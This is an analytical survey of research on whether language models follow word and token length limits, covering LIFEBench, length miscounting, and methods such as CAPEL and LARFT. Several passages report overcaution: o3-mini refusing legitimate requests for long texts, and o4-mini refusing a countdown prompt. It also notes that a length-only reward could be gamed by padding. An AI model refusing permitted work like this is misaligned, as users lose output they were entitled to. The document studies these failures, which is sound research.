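These figures are approximate because the search relies on a list of phrases. It would count an 8,000-word story in which a character apologises as a refusal with an attempt, and longer stories have more room for such a line. It also misses answers that end early without comment. At a target of 8,192 words, GPT-4o's average answer was more than 80% too short, so many of its short answers must have contained none of the phrases.

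o3-mini's refusals weren't caused by an inability to write at length. With a target of exactly 8,192 words, it averaged 66% too short and scored 16.7. With a minimum of 8,192 words, its average shortfall was only 12% and it scored 76.2, the best result of any model. Changing "equal to" to "at least" was enough to make it write the text far more often. The refusals also affected the quality ratings, where o3-mini's score for relevance fell from 9.2 at 1,024 words to 3.9 at 8,192.

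Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, also made OpenAI's models too ready to refuse requests for long answers. To check whether the problem started earlier, they tested four base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. Each prompt included worked examples and asked for 8,192 words. The base models averaged 567 to 1,090 words, and 5% to 21% of their answers contained a refusal phrase. The researchers conclude that the short answers and the refusals come mainly from the first stage of training, on a large body of general text.

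This is in tension with Bai and colleagues' finding that the longest answers in the fine-tuning data limit how much a model writes. The base-model test can't resolve the conflict, because the base models may have copied the length of the worked examples, if those were short, and may have picked up refusals from chatbot conversations in their training text. Bai and colleagues also got GLM-4-9B to write more than 10,000 words by changing only the later training, so fine-tuning can largely supply what the first stage leaves out.

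Planning helped too. The researchers wrote outlines by hand, like tables of contents. Four models refined these and then wrote creative texts of 8,192 words, scoring between 67 and 76, compared with between 2 and 12 in the main test. The comparison isn't exact, because the main-test scores cover all four categories of task. Two of the models were also limited to 8,192 tokens per reply, too few for 8,192 words of English, so they may have written the texts in several parts, much as AgentWrite does.

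### Scores for newer models

All 26 models are now well over a year old, and later LIFEBench results cover few of their successors. Xie and Lee tested GPT-4.1 on the exact limits, and it scored 62.9. This would have placed it second to o3-mini in the original test, although it isn't a reasoning model. GPT-4.1 mini scored 51.1. Every model they tested with a plain instruction hit the exact length less than 5% of the time. Their score for GPT-4o mini was 50.3, close to the original 51.9, so the two sets of results seem comparable.

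They also report that OpenAI's reasoning models have controlled length well since o3-mini. In their own test with targets of 1 to 1,000 words, o4-mini missed by an average of 4% and hit the exact length 41.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 missed by an average of 24% and hit the exact length 1.9% of the time.

Other papers have changed the benchmark, so their scores don't belong in the same ranking. When Zhang, Du and colleagues used it in 2026 to test the LARFT training method, they left out the 4,096- and 8,192-word targets because their base models couldn't write that much. They also describe Length Score as the percentage of answers within an acceptable distance of the target, which differs from the original formula. *Length Value Model* (2026) keeps the tasks and targets but counts tokens instead of words.

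*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research and write professional reports, provides a little indirect evidence about more recent models. It included a test on 24 cases with a target of 1,200 words, which is in the middle of LIFEBench's range. The target brought the average lengths of the models' reports much closer together, so the models were responding to it, but MiniMax and GLM models still tended to write too much and Gemma too little.

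## Whether models overshoot short targets and undershoot long ones

Zhang and colleagues write that most models overshoot short targets and undershoot long ones, a claim that is also common elsewhere. This means that under an exact limit, a model's average length deviation is positive at short targets and negative at long ones, changing sign once in between. Many published figures can't be used to test this because they omit the sign of the deviation or count errors in only one direction.

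### At-most and at-least limits

At-most limits can reveal only overshoot, and at-least limits only undershoot. These are the average Length Scores of the 26 LIFEBench models at eight of the ten targets:

| Target | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | 100 |
| 32 | 88 | 99 |
| 128 | 92 | 99 |
| 512 | 92 | 97 |
| 1,024 | 95 | 86 |
| 2,048 | 97 | 65 |
| 4,096 | 98 | 47 |
| 8,192 | 99 | 27 |

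Failures on at-most limits cluster at 16 and 32 words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 53 and 60 at those targets but above 95 at every target of 512 words or more. At-least scores start to fall at 1,024 words, and at 8,192 words 18 of the 26 models scored below 40. The at-least drop looks steeper partly because Length Score deducts more for answers that are too short than for answers that are too long.

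Both columns fit the claim, but they would also fit a model that ignored the limit. A model that wrote 600 words every time would exceed every maximum up to 512 words and fall short of every minimum from 1,024 words up. The table therefore provides little evidence about how models err when they try to meet a target length.

The models also differ more than the averages show. Sixteen of them scored lowest on at-most limits when the maximum was 16 words, but six others, including o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lowest when it was 512. For example, o1-mini scored 95.5 with a maximum of 16 words and 75.4 with a maximum of 512.

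### The size of the error under exact limits

Exact limits are a better test because a model can miss them in either direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average miss fell from 91% at a target of 16 words to 9% at 512, then rose to 42% at 8,192. These averages ignore whether each response was too long or too short, so they could come from a model that overshoots short targets and undershoots long ones, or from one that undershoots both.

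If the average miss is above 100%, some answers must have been too long, because an answer can't be more than 100% too short. A smaller average doesn't by itself show the direction of the misses. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct missed the longest targets, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 words, by an average of 111%, 123% and 106%, so some of its answers were far too long.

With a minimum of 2,048 words, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell short by 46% on average. With a maximum of 2,048 words it scored 98, so it can't have broken the limit often, yet its average excess across all answers was 21%. If 2% of the answers broke the limit, those answers must have averaged more than ten times the limit. The model was one of the open models that sometimes ran on by repeating themselves, which probably explains these answers.

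### The direction of the error under exact limits

An appendix to the LIFEBench paper gives average deviations with their signs, separately for English and Chinese. The next table summarises 19 of the 26 entries, including all the OpenAI and Claude models. It shows the median of the models' average deviations and how many of the 19 overshot on average:

| Target | English, median | English, too long | Chinese, median | Chinese, too long |
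|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +3% | 13 | +20% | 13 |
| 32 | +1% | 11 | +5% | 10 |
| 64 | +1% | 10 | +1% | 10 |
| 128 | −1% | 7 | +18% | 14 |
| 256 | +7% | 14 | +22% | 16 |
| 512 | +18% | 14 | +20% | 15 |
| 1,024 | +5% | 11 | +1% | 10 |
| 2,048 | −3% | 6 | −9% | 7 |
| 4,096 | −23% | 4 | −12% | 4 |
| 8,192 | −61% | 0 | −34% | 1 |

The claim that models undershoot long targets is well supported. Most of these models wrote too little when the target was 4,096 words, and all of them did when it was 8,192 words in English.

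The evidence that models overshoot short targets is much weaker than the evidence that they undershoot long ones. In English, the median model was within 3% of the target from 16 to 128 words, and overshoot was greatest at 512 words, which few people would call short. Zhang and colleagues described the pattern based on an experiment whose shortest target was 128 words, so by "short" they mostly meant a few hundred words.

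Some models do overshoot short targets. With English and Chinese combined, five of the 26 averaged more than twice the target at 16 words. At that target, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 41% too long in English and 109% too long in Chinese, so the left side of its U-shaped curve does reflect overshoot. In English, the overshoot was gone by 32 words, and from 512 words up its answers were increasingly too short. Doubao 1.5 Pro is a counterexample, because its English answers were too short on average at all ten targets, by 41% at 16 words, 2% at 2,048 and 61% at 8,192.

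Some models started to undershoot at higher targets in Chinese than in English because they tended to write more relative to the target in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Chinese answers were still 4% too long at a target of 8,192 characters, while its English answers were 17% too short at 8,192 words.

Signed averages can also mislead, because answers that are too long and too short cancel out. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's English answers at 2,048 words averaged only 8% too long because a few enormous answers offset many short ones. Its score at that target, with both languages combined, was only 11.8. Median answer lengths would avoid this problem, but Zhang and colleagues don't publish them for each model.

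Two results from other benchmarks look like exceptions to the claim that models overshoot short targets and undershoot long ones. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded maximum lengths most often when the maximum was above 200 words. Overshoot also begins to grow there in LIFEBench, so the two benchmarks agree more with each other than with the claim. In the second exception, Zhan and colleagues set exact targets of 5 to 12 words for models that included several from 2026, and some wordings led to undershoot more often than overshoot.

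### Correcting the error by asking for a different number

If a model misses in a predictable direction, a user could compensate by asking for a different length. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a collection of 19,299 video transcripts. They asked for summaries of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words and allowed a tolerance of 10% either side of the target.

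Asked for summaries of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, Llama 3 wrote an average of 49.6, 97.9, 136.9 and 169.8 words. The summaries were about 1% short at 50 words, 2% at 100, 9% at 150 and 15% at 200. Each 50-word increase in the target lengthened the average summary by less, first by 48 words, then 39, then 33.

Whether the model overshot or undershot the 50-word target depended on the set-up. In these tests, the researchers began the model's reply with a restatement of the instruction, and the summaries fell slightly short of 50 words. Without that opening, they averaged 52.7 words.

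To find out what to ask for, Retkowski and Waibel generated summaries with random targets between 25 and 300 words and fitted a curve to the results. If T is the length the user wants, the number to put in the request is:

23.7904 + 0.000043 × T + 0.01226 × T² − 0.000033 × T³

For a 100-word summary, the four terms are about 23.8, 0, 122.6 and −33, so the user should ask for 113 words. For a 200-word summary, they are about 23.8, 0, 490.4 and −264, and the user should ask for 250. The results were mixed:

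| Wanted | Requested | Average, uncorrected | Average, corrected | Within 10%, uncorrected | Within 10%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 100 | 113 | 97.9 | 107.3 | 84.0% | 61.7% |
| 150 | 188 | 136.9 | 164.4 | 55.6% | 49.3% |
| 200 | 250 | 169.8 | 209.3 | 26.8% | 49.5% |

The correction helped at 200 words, where the model had fallen well short, but it made compliance worse at 100 and 150. It was too strong in every case where it changed the request. At 100 words, it added 13 words to the request to fix an average shortfall of two. Linear interpolation between the uncorrected and corrected averages suggests requesting about 103, 168 and 238 words instead of 113, 188 and 250. Retkowski and Waibel suggest using a better-fitting curve or applying the correction only where the shortfall is large.

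The formula also fails near the top of the range. For a 300-word summary, it gives a prompt length of 236 words, although the model already wrote too little when asked for 200. Above about 250 words, the formula's result falls as the desired length increases, because the cubic term grows faster than the others and pulls the result down.

Better coefficients could bring the average length closer to the target, but changing the requested number doesn't make the model more consistent. The corrected 200-word summaries had a standard deviation of 30 words, while the tolerance band allowed only 20 words either way. If the lengths followed a bell curve centred exactly on 200, about half would still have missed the band.

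The right correction also depends on the model. Retkowski and Waibel mention another team that asked for 25 words when it wanted 50-word news summaries, because asking for 50 produced longer ones. Llama 3 needed no correction at 50 words. In their own comparison, three non-Llama models tended to write too much at short targets, and Mistral NeMo came within 10% of a 50-word target only 14.5% of the time. Beyond about 125 words, these models also began to write too little. The newer Llama 3.1 needed less correction than Llama 3, since 67.2% of its 200-word summaries were within 10% of the target without any.

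This comparison fits the claim better than LIFEBench does, but its turning point is very different. The summaries became too short at targets of a little over 100 words, while the median English result in LIFEBench was still 5% too long at a target of 1,024 words. There is no general length at which models switch from writing too much to writing too little.

### A habitual length or a ceiling

One explanation for the pattern is that each model has a habitual length, the amount it would write if the request named no limit, and that its answers drift towards it. A simple version is:

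output length = target + p × (habitual length − target)

Here p is the strength of the pull, from 0 for a model that follows the target perfectly to 1 for a model that ignores it. The model overshoots targets below its habitual length and undershoots targets above it, so the error should change sign at that length.

The other explanation is a ceiling on how much a model will write in one answer, which Bai and colleagues linked to the longest examples in its training data. A model with a ceiling of 1,000 words could meet any target up to 1,000 but would fall short of longer ones. Under this explanation, the error would go from zero to negative as targets grew but would never be positive, because a ceiling can't cause overshoot.

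A constant pull toward a habitual length doesn't fit the LIFEBench figures. When asked for 8,192 words in English, the median model's answer was 61% too short. If the habitual length is 400 words, the pull would have to move answers about 64% of the way from the requested length to the habitual one. The same pull would turn a 16-word request into an answer of about 260 words, but the median model was only 3% over. If habit is responsible, the pull must be very weak at short targets and much stronger at long ones, which is plausible if models can keep track of length over a sentence or two but lose track in longer texts.

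Habitual lengths also vary with the request. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models factual questions with no length limit. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 23 tokens for questions about tweets, where the reference answers averaged 4, and 142 tokens for questions from Google searches, where they averaged 27. Llama-3.1-8B wrote hundreds of tokens for both kinds of question. In a sample of answers from ten of the models, only about 42% of the text directly answered the question. The rest included explanations, extra facts, pleasantries and irrelevant material. To predict where a model should switch from overshooting to undershooting, researchers would therefore need to measure its habitual length on the same requests they use to test limits. LIFEBench has no requests without a limit, so its results can't test such a prediction.

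Llama 3's summaries averaged 162 words when Retkowski and Waibel set no limit. When they asked for 50, 100 or 150 words, the average was slightly or clearly too short each time, which counts against the idea that the model drifts towards its usual length. A fixed maximum length doesn't fit the results either, because the summaries kept getting longer as the requested length rose, reaching 209 words for a request of 250.

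Xie and Lee found that, with a plain instruction, GPT-4.1's average error rose steadily as the target went from 1 to 1,000 words, reaching about 300 words. A pull towards one length should instead make the error smallest near that length and larger on both sides. They don't report whether the outputs were too long or too short, and the steady rise would also fit a model that loses accuracy as texts get longer. For DeepSeek-V3, they found occasional spikes in error of more than 2,000 words, which can only be overshoot because the targets were 1,000 words or less.

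More recent models respond to a stated maximum even when their usual answer would already fit within it. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) compares eight models on 28 topics. With no limit, average lengths ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. With maximums of 50 to 200 words, answers stayed close to the limit. With a maximum of 1,000, Grok 4 wrote 280 words, about 50% more than with no limit, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881, at least roughly double its usual length. Models evidently treat the maximum as a suggestion of how much to write as well as a limit, though the wide range at 1,000 means that habit could still have a large effect.

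The evidence for a ceiling is stronger at long targets, but only for some models. Converting three models' average deviations in English back into words, to the nearest hundred, gives:

| Target | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 2,048 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 4,300 |
| 8,192 | 1,000 | 4,300 | 1,600 |

GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words whether the target was 1,024 or 8,192, as expected if its output length has a ceiling. Claude wrote more as the target rose, but its output grew more slowly than the target, so its shortfall gradually increased. o3-mini stayed close to targets up to 4,096 words but fell far short of longer ones, largely because it refused many of the longest requests.

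Even for GPT-4o, it is hard to tell whether the model is unable to write more or just tends to stop there, because it wrote about the same amount in HelloBench with no stated minimum. A limit on how much it can write also would not explain its small overshoot at 256 and 512 words, of 12% and 10%.

When Zhang and colleagues supplied outlines, four models' average miss at 8,192 words fell to between 9% and 16%, so models that stop early aren't always incapable of producing long texts. An outline may replace one long target with several shorter ones, each within the range that the model handles well. This would help whether models had a ceiling on length or only a habit of stopping early, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two caused the misses.

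Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability that four open models gave the end token when only the requested length changed. Up to about 2,048 words, requests for longer outputs generally lowered the token's probability or raw score, though only two models showed the pattern clearly in both measures. At the longest targets, the trend often reversed, which neither a constant pull on output length nor a sharp ceiling would predict. The stated length therefore affects when a model stops, but it seems to lose its normal effect at targets of several thousand words.

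The results suggest that a ceiling on answer length makes models like GPT-4o undershoot long targets, and that the overshoot at a few hundred words comes from something closer to habit. But a single cause could still explain both, such as a gradual loss of control over length that makes models fall back on their habitual lengths. A better test would give the same exact targets to two sets of requests that usually get answers of different lengths. If habit causes the errors, models should switch from overshooting to undershooting at a different length in each set. If a ceiling causes them, answers in both sets should start to fall short at the same length.

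## 2025 and 2026: whether models can count what they write

When a model asked for 500 words stops at 400, it may have lost count, or it may have stopped for some other reason. A habitual length or a ceiling on answer length could cause the same miss even in a model that knew exactly how much it had written. The difference is easier to see if the miss has two parts:

output length − target length = (output length − estimated length) + (estimated length − target length)

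The estimated length is the model's own estimate of how long its text is. The first bracket is the miscount, and the second is the part of the miss that shows up in the model's own estimate. Suppose a model asked for 500 words writes 400. If it estimates that it wrote 490, miscounting accounts for 90 of the missing 100 words. If it estimates 410, miscounting accounts for only ten, and a better count would hardly help.

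### Word counts that models report themselves

Zhang and colleagues gave the LIFEBench models targets of 128 to 8,192 words and asked them to end each answer with its actual word count, not to repeat the target. Most models wrote too much at short targets and underreported the count, but wrote too little at long targets and overreported it. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number regardless of how many words it had written.

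The researchers conclude that poor awareness of length may partly explain why models miss the limits. The most accurate reports of length came from o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These four include the three models with the highest Length Scores under exact limits.

However, the target was still in the prompt when the models reported their counts, and the reported counts were usually closer to the target than the actual lengths were. A model that adjusts its estimate towards the requested number will underestimate answers that are too long and overestimate answers that are too short, regardless of why it stopped writing. So although the reports are unreliable, miscounting may not be why the models missed the target.

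In a second test, the models had to insert a marker after every 100 words, which left no final number to copy. At short and moderate targets, most models kept the gaps close to 100 words. At longer targets some did not, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gaps ranged from 50 to 800 words. The results exclude models that produced fewer than 20 answers with a marker, so they may overstate how well the models did as a group.

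o3-mini kept its markers about 100 words apart at every target, yet in the main test it refused many of the requests for 8,192 words. Keeping track of length evidently isn't enough if the model declines to write the text.

### Counting a finished text

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested counting separately from writing. Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summarised US government reports to random target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. The researchers then gave each model its own summaries and asked how long they were. They collected 1,000 summaries in all and repeated the test with words and sentences.

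The models' estimates of length and their control of it both got worse as the texts got longer. Xiao and colleagues describe the two as closely correlated, but they base this on charts of the average error in tokens, words or sentences, and that error would tend to rise with length anyway. A model that always misjudges length by 20% is off by 20 tokens at 100 tokens and by 80 at 400. Errors in estimating length and in controlling it would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other.

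Their comparison of words and tokens is more informative. Llama was much better at estimating word counts than token counts. It was also better at meeting word targets, which it missed by 33 words on average, compared with 109 tokens for token targets. We would expect this if miscounting causes the misses, but Llama might also do better with words at both tasks because it has seen many more requests in words than in tokens. A stronger test would check whether, among summaries with the same target, the model misjudged length most in those that missed the target by the most.

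Xie and Lee gave 11 models sentences of one to ten words in English, or one to ten characters in Chinese, and asked for the count with no working. In Chinese, average accuracy fell from 99% for one character to 60% for five and 10% for ten. Accuracy in English also fell steeply. But they asked for the number of "tokens" and scored the answers against the number of words or characters. A model that took the question literally would have been marked wrong, so these figures may understate how well the models count.

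### Dividing the error among four skills

Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, tried to measure how much of the error comes from counting. They compared writing to a target with four separate skills and tested each one on four models, including GPT-4o:

- **Identifying:** The model copies a text and writes a running number after every word. Its error is the gap between its final number and the true count, after a correction for mistakes it also makes when every word is the letter "A".
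- **Counting:** The model writes the running number less often, such as once every 16 words. The error is whatever this adds to the identifying error.
- **Planning:** The model gives each section of an answer a word budget. The error is the gap between the total budget and the target.
- **Aligning:** The error is the gap between the length the model believes it has written and the target.

Counting contributed most to the overall error, followed by identifying, aligning and planning. The planning errors were 0.00 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 0.04 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for GPT-4o mini. The paper gives no unit, but these are probably percentages, because it describes the plans as meeting the targets well. Writing a plan first lowered the final error by 8.9 percentage points for Qwen and 5.3 for GPT-4o, but raised it by 2.1 for GPT-4o mini.

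The ranking depends on how the researchers divide the error. They divide the model's actual miss among the four causes in proportion to the error measured for each. Suppose the errors are 10% for identifying, 30% for counting, 0% for planning and 10% for aligning, and the model's answers miss their targets by 20%. Counting makes up 30 of the 50 points, so it gets 12 percentage points of the miss. The shares always add up to the whole miss, so the method can't reveal a fifth cause, such as a refusal. The researchers also assume that models make the same counting errors when writing a text as when copying one.

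### Giving the model a correct count

A more direct test is to supply the count and see whether the misses disappear. Yuan, Tan and colleagues did this with MarkerGen, in which a program counts the words and inserts the running total into the unfinished answer. For comparison, they had the model write the totals itself. These are the average misses for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a set of factual questions:

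| Words between markers | Model writes the total | Program writes the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| 16 | 34.6% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 32.5% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 20.4% | 5.2% |

Correct totals reduced the miss by at least two-thirds at every spacing, which is good evidence that the model uses the totals it sees. But with a plan and no markers, the same model missed by only 8.7%, less than when it wrote its own totals. The researchers kept the best of several attempts, so that figure understates the model's usual miss. Still, the result suggests that the model doesn't normally control length by keeping an explicit count, so its errors on counting tests may not be the ones that affect its ordinary writing.

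The full MarkerGen method places markers closer together as the text nears its target length. For a 200-word target, they come after 100, 150 and 175 words, and so on. Across five models and four sets of tasks, outputs missed the target length by about 5.5% on average, compared with 17% for planning alone. The method also drafts an answer without enforcing the length before rewriting it with markers, and tries again if the result still misses, so some of the improvement may come from these other steps.

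Xiao and colleagues used a simpler counter. At the end of each sentence, a program paused the model and inserted the length so far, in whichever unit the request had used. The prompt explained what the number meant. These are the results for summaries of government reports, with the plain request first in each cell:

| Model | Average miss, in words | Within 10 words of the target | Exact number of sentences |
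|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.7 → 32.0 | 8.3% → 38.5% | 16.4% → 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 → 21.2 | 6.1% → 47.5% | 35.6% → 79.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.8 → 16.2 | 14.3% → 43.2% | 46.6% → 80.1% |

The counter cut the size of the misses, in words, by roughly half or more. Most summaries still missed by more than ten words, partly because the counter gave the count only at the end of a sentence, and one more sentence can easily add 20 words.

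The sentence targets don't have this problem. The counter gave the model the exact number of sentences it had written just when it had to decide whether to stop, yet Qwen3-4B still wrote the wrong number of sentences in more than half of its summaries. Miscounting can't explain those failures unless the counter and the scoring program divided the text differently. For Qwen3-8B, adding a worked example of how to use the counter raised the share of exact answers from 79.5% to 94.8%, so the model had the right number before but didn't always use it.

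### Making the model count in its answer

Xie and Lee's method, CAPEL, needs no outside program while the model writes. They prompt the model to put a countdown number before every word, as in "5 Rain 4 fell 3 on 2 the 1 harbour", and to stop at zero. A program then removes the numbers. The model doesn't have to keep a separate count of the words it has written, because the last number is always in the text.

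For passages of 1 to 1,000 English words, the countdown raised GPT-4.1's share of exact hits from 1.9% to 94.2%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.7% to 86.8%. On LIFEBench's exact limits, GPT-4.1's Length Score rose from 62.9 to 85.9 and its exact hits from 4.5% to 39.1%. On MT-Bench-LI, GPT-4.1's exact hits rose from 9.7% to 74.9% according to the results table, but the abstract gives the final figure as more than 95%.

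The countdown made some models miss by more on average. o4-mini's exact hits on the 1-to-1,000-word passages rose from 41.6% to 51.2%, but its average miss grew from 4% to 48%. Xie and Lee found that it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers, and they suspect that the countdown looked like an attempt to make it reveal its reasoning. Qwen3-4B's average miss on LIFEBench grew from 23% to 57%.

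The method also uses many output tokens. Even if every number and every word took only one token, an 8,192-word answer would need 16,384 tokens, which is GPT-4o mini's entire output cap. GPT-4o mini's Length Score with the countdown was close to zero at that target.

In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) had models count words in a draft. In one prompt, they told the model to number each word of a draft summary and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. In another, they asked for an outline, a draft and a careful word count. They tested six models on one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, with eight targets from 20 to 5,000 words and five attempts at each.

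The better of the two counting prompts beat the better of two plain prompts for four of the six models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved most, from an average miss of 14.1% to 8.8%. But the wording of the plain request mattered more than counting. When the researchers replaced "Summarize this document into" with "Transform this document into", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average miss rose from 14.1% to 26.8%. Llama 3.1 70B missed by only 2.7% with a plain prompt, so it had little room to improve.

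Five of the six models did better with the plain prompt when writing a story. Akinfaderin and colleagues suggest that planning and counting help more with condensing a text than with inventing one. However, the story prompt they print includes instructions to write an outline and meet an exact length, but no instruction to count, so it tests only planning.

### Training a model to count

LARFT, the 2026 training method, combines a reward for hitting the target with practice in counting. Zhang, Du and colleagues had each model write four answers to every request and rewarded each answer by its length:

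reward = max(0, 1 − relative deviation)

The relative deviation is the length deviation without its sign. For a target of 500 words, answers of 450 and 550 words both score 0.9, and any answer of 1,000 words or more scores zero. Training raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average. The model also receives its own answers with a request to count the words, and learns to give the correct number. This counting task has the most weight at the start of training, and its weight falls to zero by the end.

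The researchers trained four small models on 8,732 requests for 10 to 4,000 words. The table compares the original models with versions trained on the reward alone and with LARFT:

| Model | Length Score: original | Reward alone | LARFT | Quality: original | Reward alone | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 82.1 |
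| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 62.4 |

The paper reports an average gain of 20.92 points across the three length benchmarks LIFEBench, LongBench-Write and LenCtrl-Bench. That figure mixes units, because it averages the gains in Length Score, the gains in S_l and the reduction in LenCtrl-Bench's error, which is in words. Without LenCtrl-Bench, the average gain is about 25 points.

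The Length Scores aren't comparable with the original LIFEBench results either. In 26 of the 28 rows of the paper's main table, the score equals 100 × e^(−2 × average miss). The original formula scores each answer separately and penalises undershoot more heavily. LARFT's best model missed by 10.8% on average, for a score of 80.6 in this table. If all its answers had been 10.8% too short, the original formula would have given 58.

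LARFT lowered scores on four benchmarks of general ability by an average of 1.45 points. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.5% to 74.5%. Training on the reward alone caused almost the same drop, so the counting practice probably wasn't the cause.

Zhang, Du and colleagues also trained models only to count, to find out what the counting practice contributed. This barely changed how well the models met length targets on LIFEBench. Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. When the researchers then added the length reward, the models scored 3.93 points higher on average than models trained on the reward alone, so learning to count seems to make the reward more effective.

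They also looked for information about length inside Qwen2.5-7B by fitting a linear formula to its internal values on 100 requests. The formula could recover an answer's length fairly well from the values at the answer's last token, as early as the second of the model's 28 layers. This suggests that a model can hold information about length that it can't reliably state as a number. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model can count words, since it needs to track the position of each token to process text at all.

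### Why a working counter doesn't identify the cause

These experiments show that a correct count is enough to fix many misses, but not that miscounting caused them, because the methods change more than the count. CAPEL's countdown also instructs the model to keep going until it reaches zero, so it could lengthen an answer that would have stopped early, whether out of habit or through a miscount. LARFT similarly rewards answers of the right length, whatever made the other answers miss.

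Miscounting is a plausible cause of small misses at moderate lengths. With a plain request, GPT-4.1 usually came within about 6% of its target on MT-Bench-LI. With the countdown, it met the target exactly in most of the cases it had narrowly missed.

Miscounting is a much less plausible cause of the largest shortfalls. GPT-4o stopped at about 1,000 words when asked for 8,192 in LIFEBench, and miscounting would explain this only if the model had overestimated its length about eightfold. o3-mini came much closer to 8,192 words when the prompt used "at least" instead of "equal to", and its ability to count can't have changed much between the two prompts.

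An experiment could separate the causes by giving models false counts. If a program reported 10% more words than the model had written, a model that relied on the count should stop about 10% early, while one that stopped for other reasons should write about as much as before. MarkerGen's comparison is similar, but the model produced the wrong totals itself, and writing them may have disrupted the answer in other ways.

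### Padding under a length reward

LARFT's reward depends only on word count, so the same word repeated 500 times would earn the full reward for a 500-word target. Zhang, Du and colleagues therefore discard answers with excessive repetition, such as looping phrases, before they compare the rest. An answer that makes the same point three times in different words would probably still get through.

The quality scores in the table offer some evidence that better length control doesn't have to lower quality. DeepSeek-V3 gave these scores to the models' answers on LongBench-Write. Training on the reward alone lowered quality for three of the four models, by up to four points. With LARFT, quality rose for three models and fell by half a point for the fourth.

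But these scores may not reflect padding. The judge rated relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. An answer that grows from 600 words to 1,000 may gain on breadth even if much of the new material is unnecessary. The paper's average quality gain of 2.22 points also includes Rouge-L, which doesn't measure whether a sentence was worth including.

Supplying a count can also hurt quality. Xiao and colleagues found that, on general questions, models with the counter sometimes prioritized reaching the target over answering well. With token targets, Qwen3-8B's quality score fell from 7.83 to 6.78. After the researchers fine-tuned it on its own answers with the counts included, it scored 8.01 and came closer to the targets.

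CAPEL had a similar effect on GPT-4.1, whose quality score on MT-Bench-LI fell from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model first wrote a free draft and then revised it with the countdown, its score rose to 5.33, but the share of its responses with exactly the required length fell from 74.9% to 66.9%. This suggests that part of the loss in quality came from composing and counting at the same time. The loss also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's quality barely changed with the countdown.

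None of these scores measures padding directly. Researchers could measure it by having readers delete every sentence that adds nothing to an answer, then comparing how much they delete before and after training. If a model's answers grew by 400 words and readers deleted 300 more words than before, its length score would have improved, but the user would have gained only 100 words of useful text.

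## 2025 and 2026: limits stated in tokens or sentences

Most people set lengths in words, sentences or pages, but developers have reason to use tokens, because the number of tokens determines how long a user waits and how much computing the answer takes. Limits in these other units don't convert exactly into tokens, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

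Take the sentence "The pharmacist relabelled seventeen antihistamine bottles." It has six words. One tokenizer might keep most of them whole and produce nine tokens, including the full stop: The / pharmacist / rel / abelled / seventeen / antihist / amine / bottles / . Another might break up more of them and produce 13: The / pharmac / ist / rel / abel / led / sevent / een / antih / ist / amine / bottles / . For a text made up of such sentences, the two limits would allow very different amounts:

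| | First tokenizer | Second tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 100 tokens | 11 sentences, 66 words | 7 sentences, 42 words |
| Limit of 100 words | 16 sentences, 144 tokens | 16 sentences, 208 tokens |

Ordinary English has fewer rare words, so 100 tokens hold roughly 75 words. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) notes that token counts are most comparable within a single model because of these differences. A user can check a word limit with a word processor, but needs the right tokenizer to check a token limit.

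### LIFEBench-token

LIFEBench-token, introduced in April 2026 with *Length Value Model*, has the same 360 tasks and three kinds of limit as LIFEBench, but counts each answer in the model's own tokens. A typical instruction is "Your answer must be equal to 512 tokens." These are some of the results, with the average miss under exact limits in the second column:

| Model | Average miss | Exact | At most | At least |
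|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 35.5 | 77.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 135% | 37.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 131% | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 35.5 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
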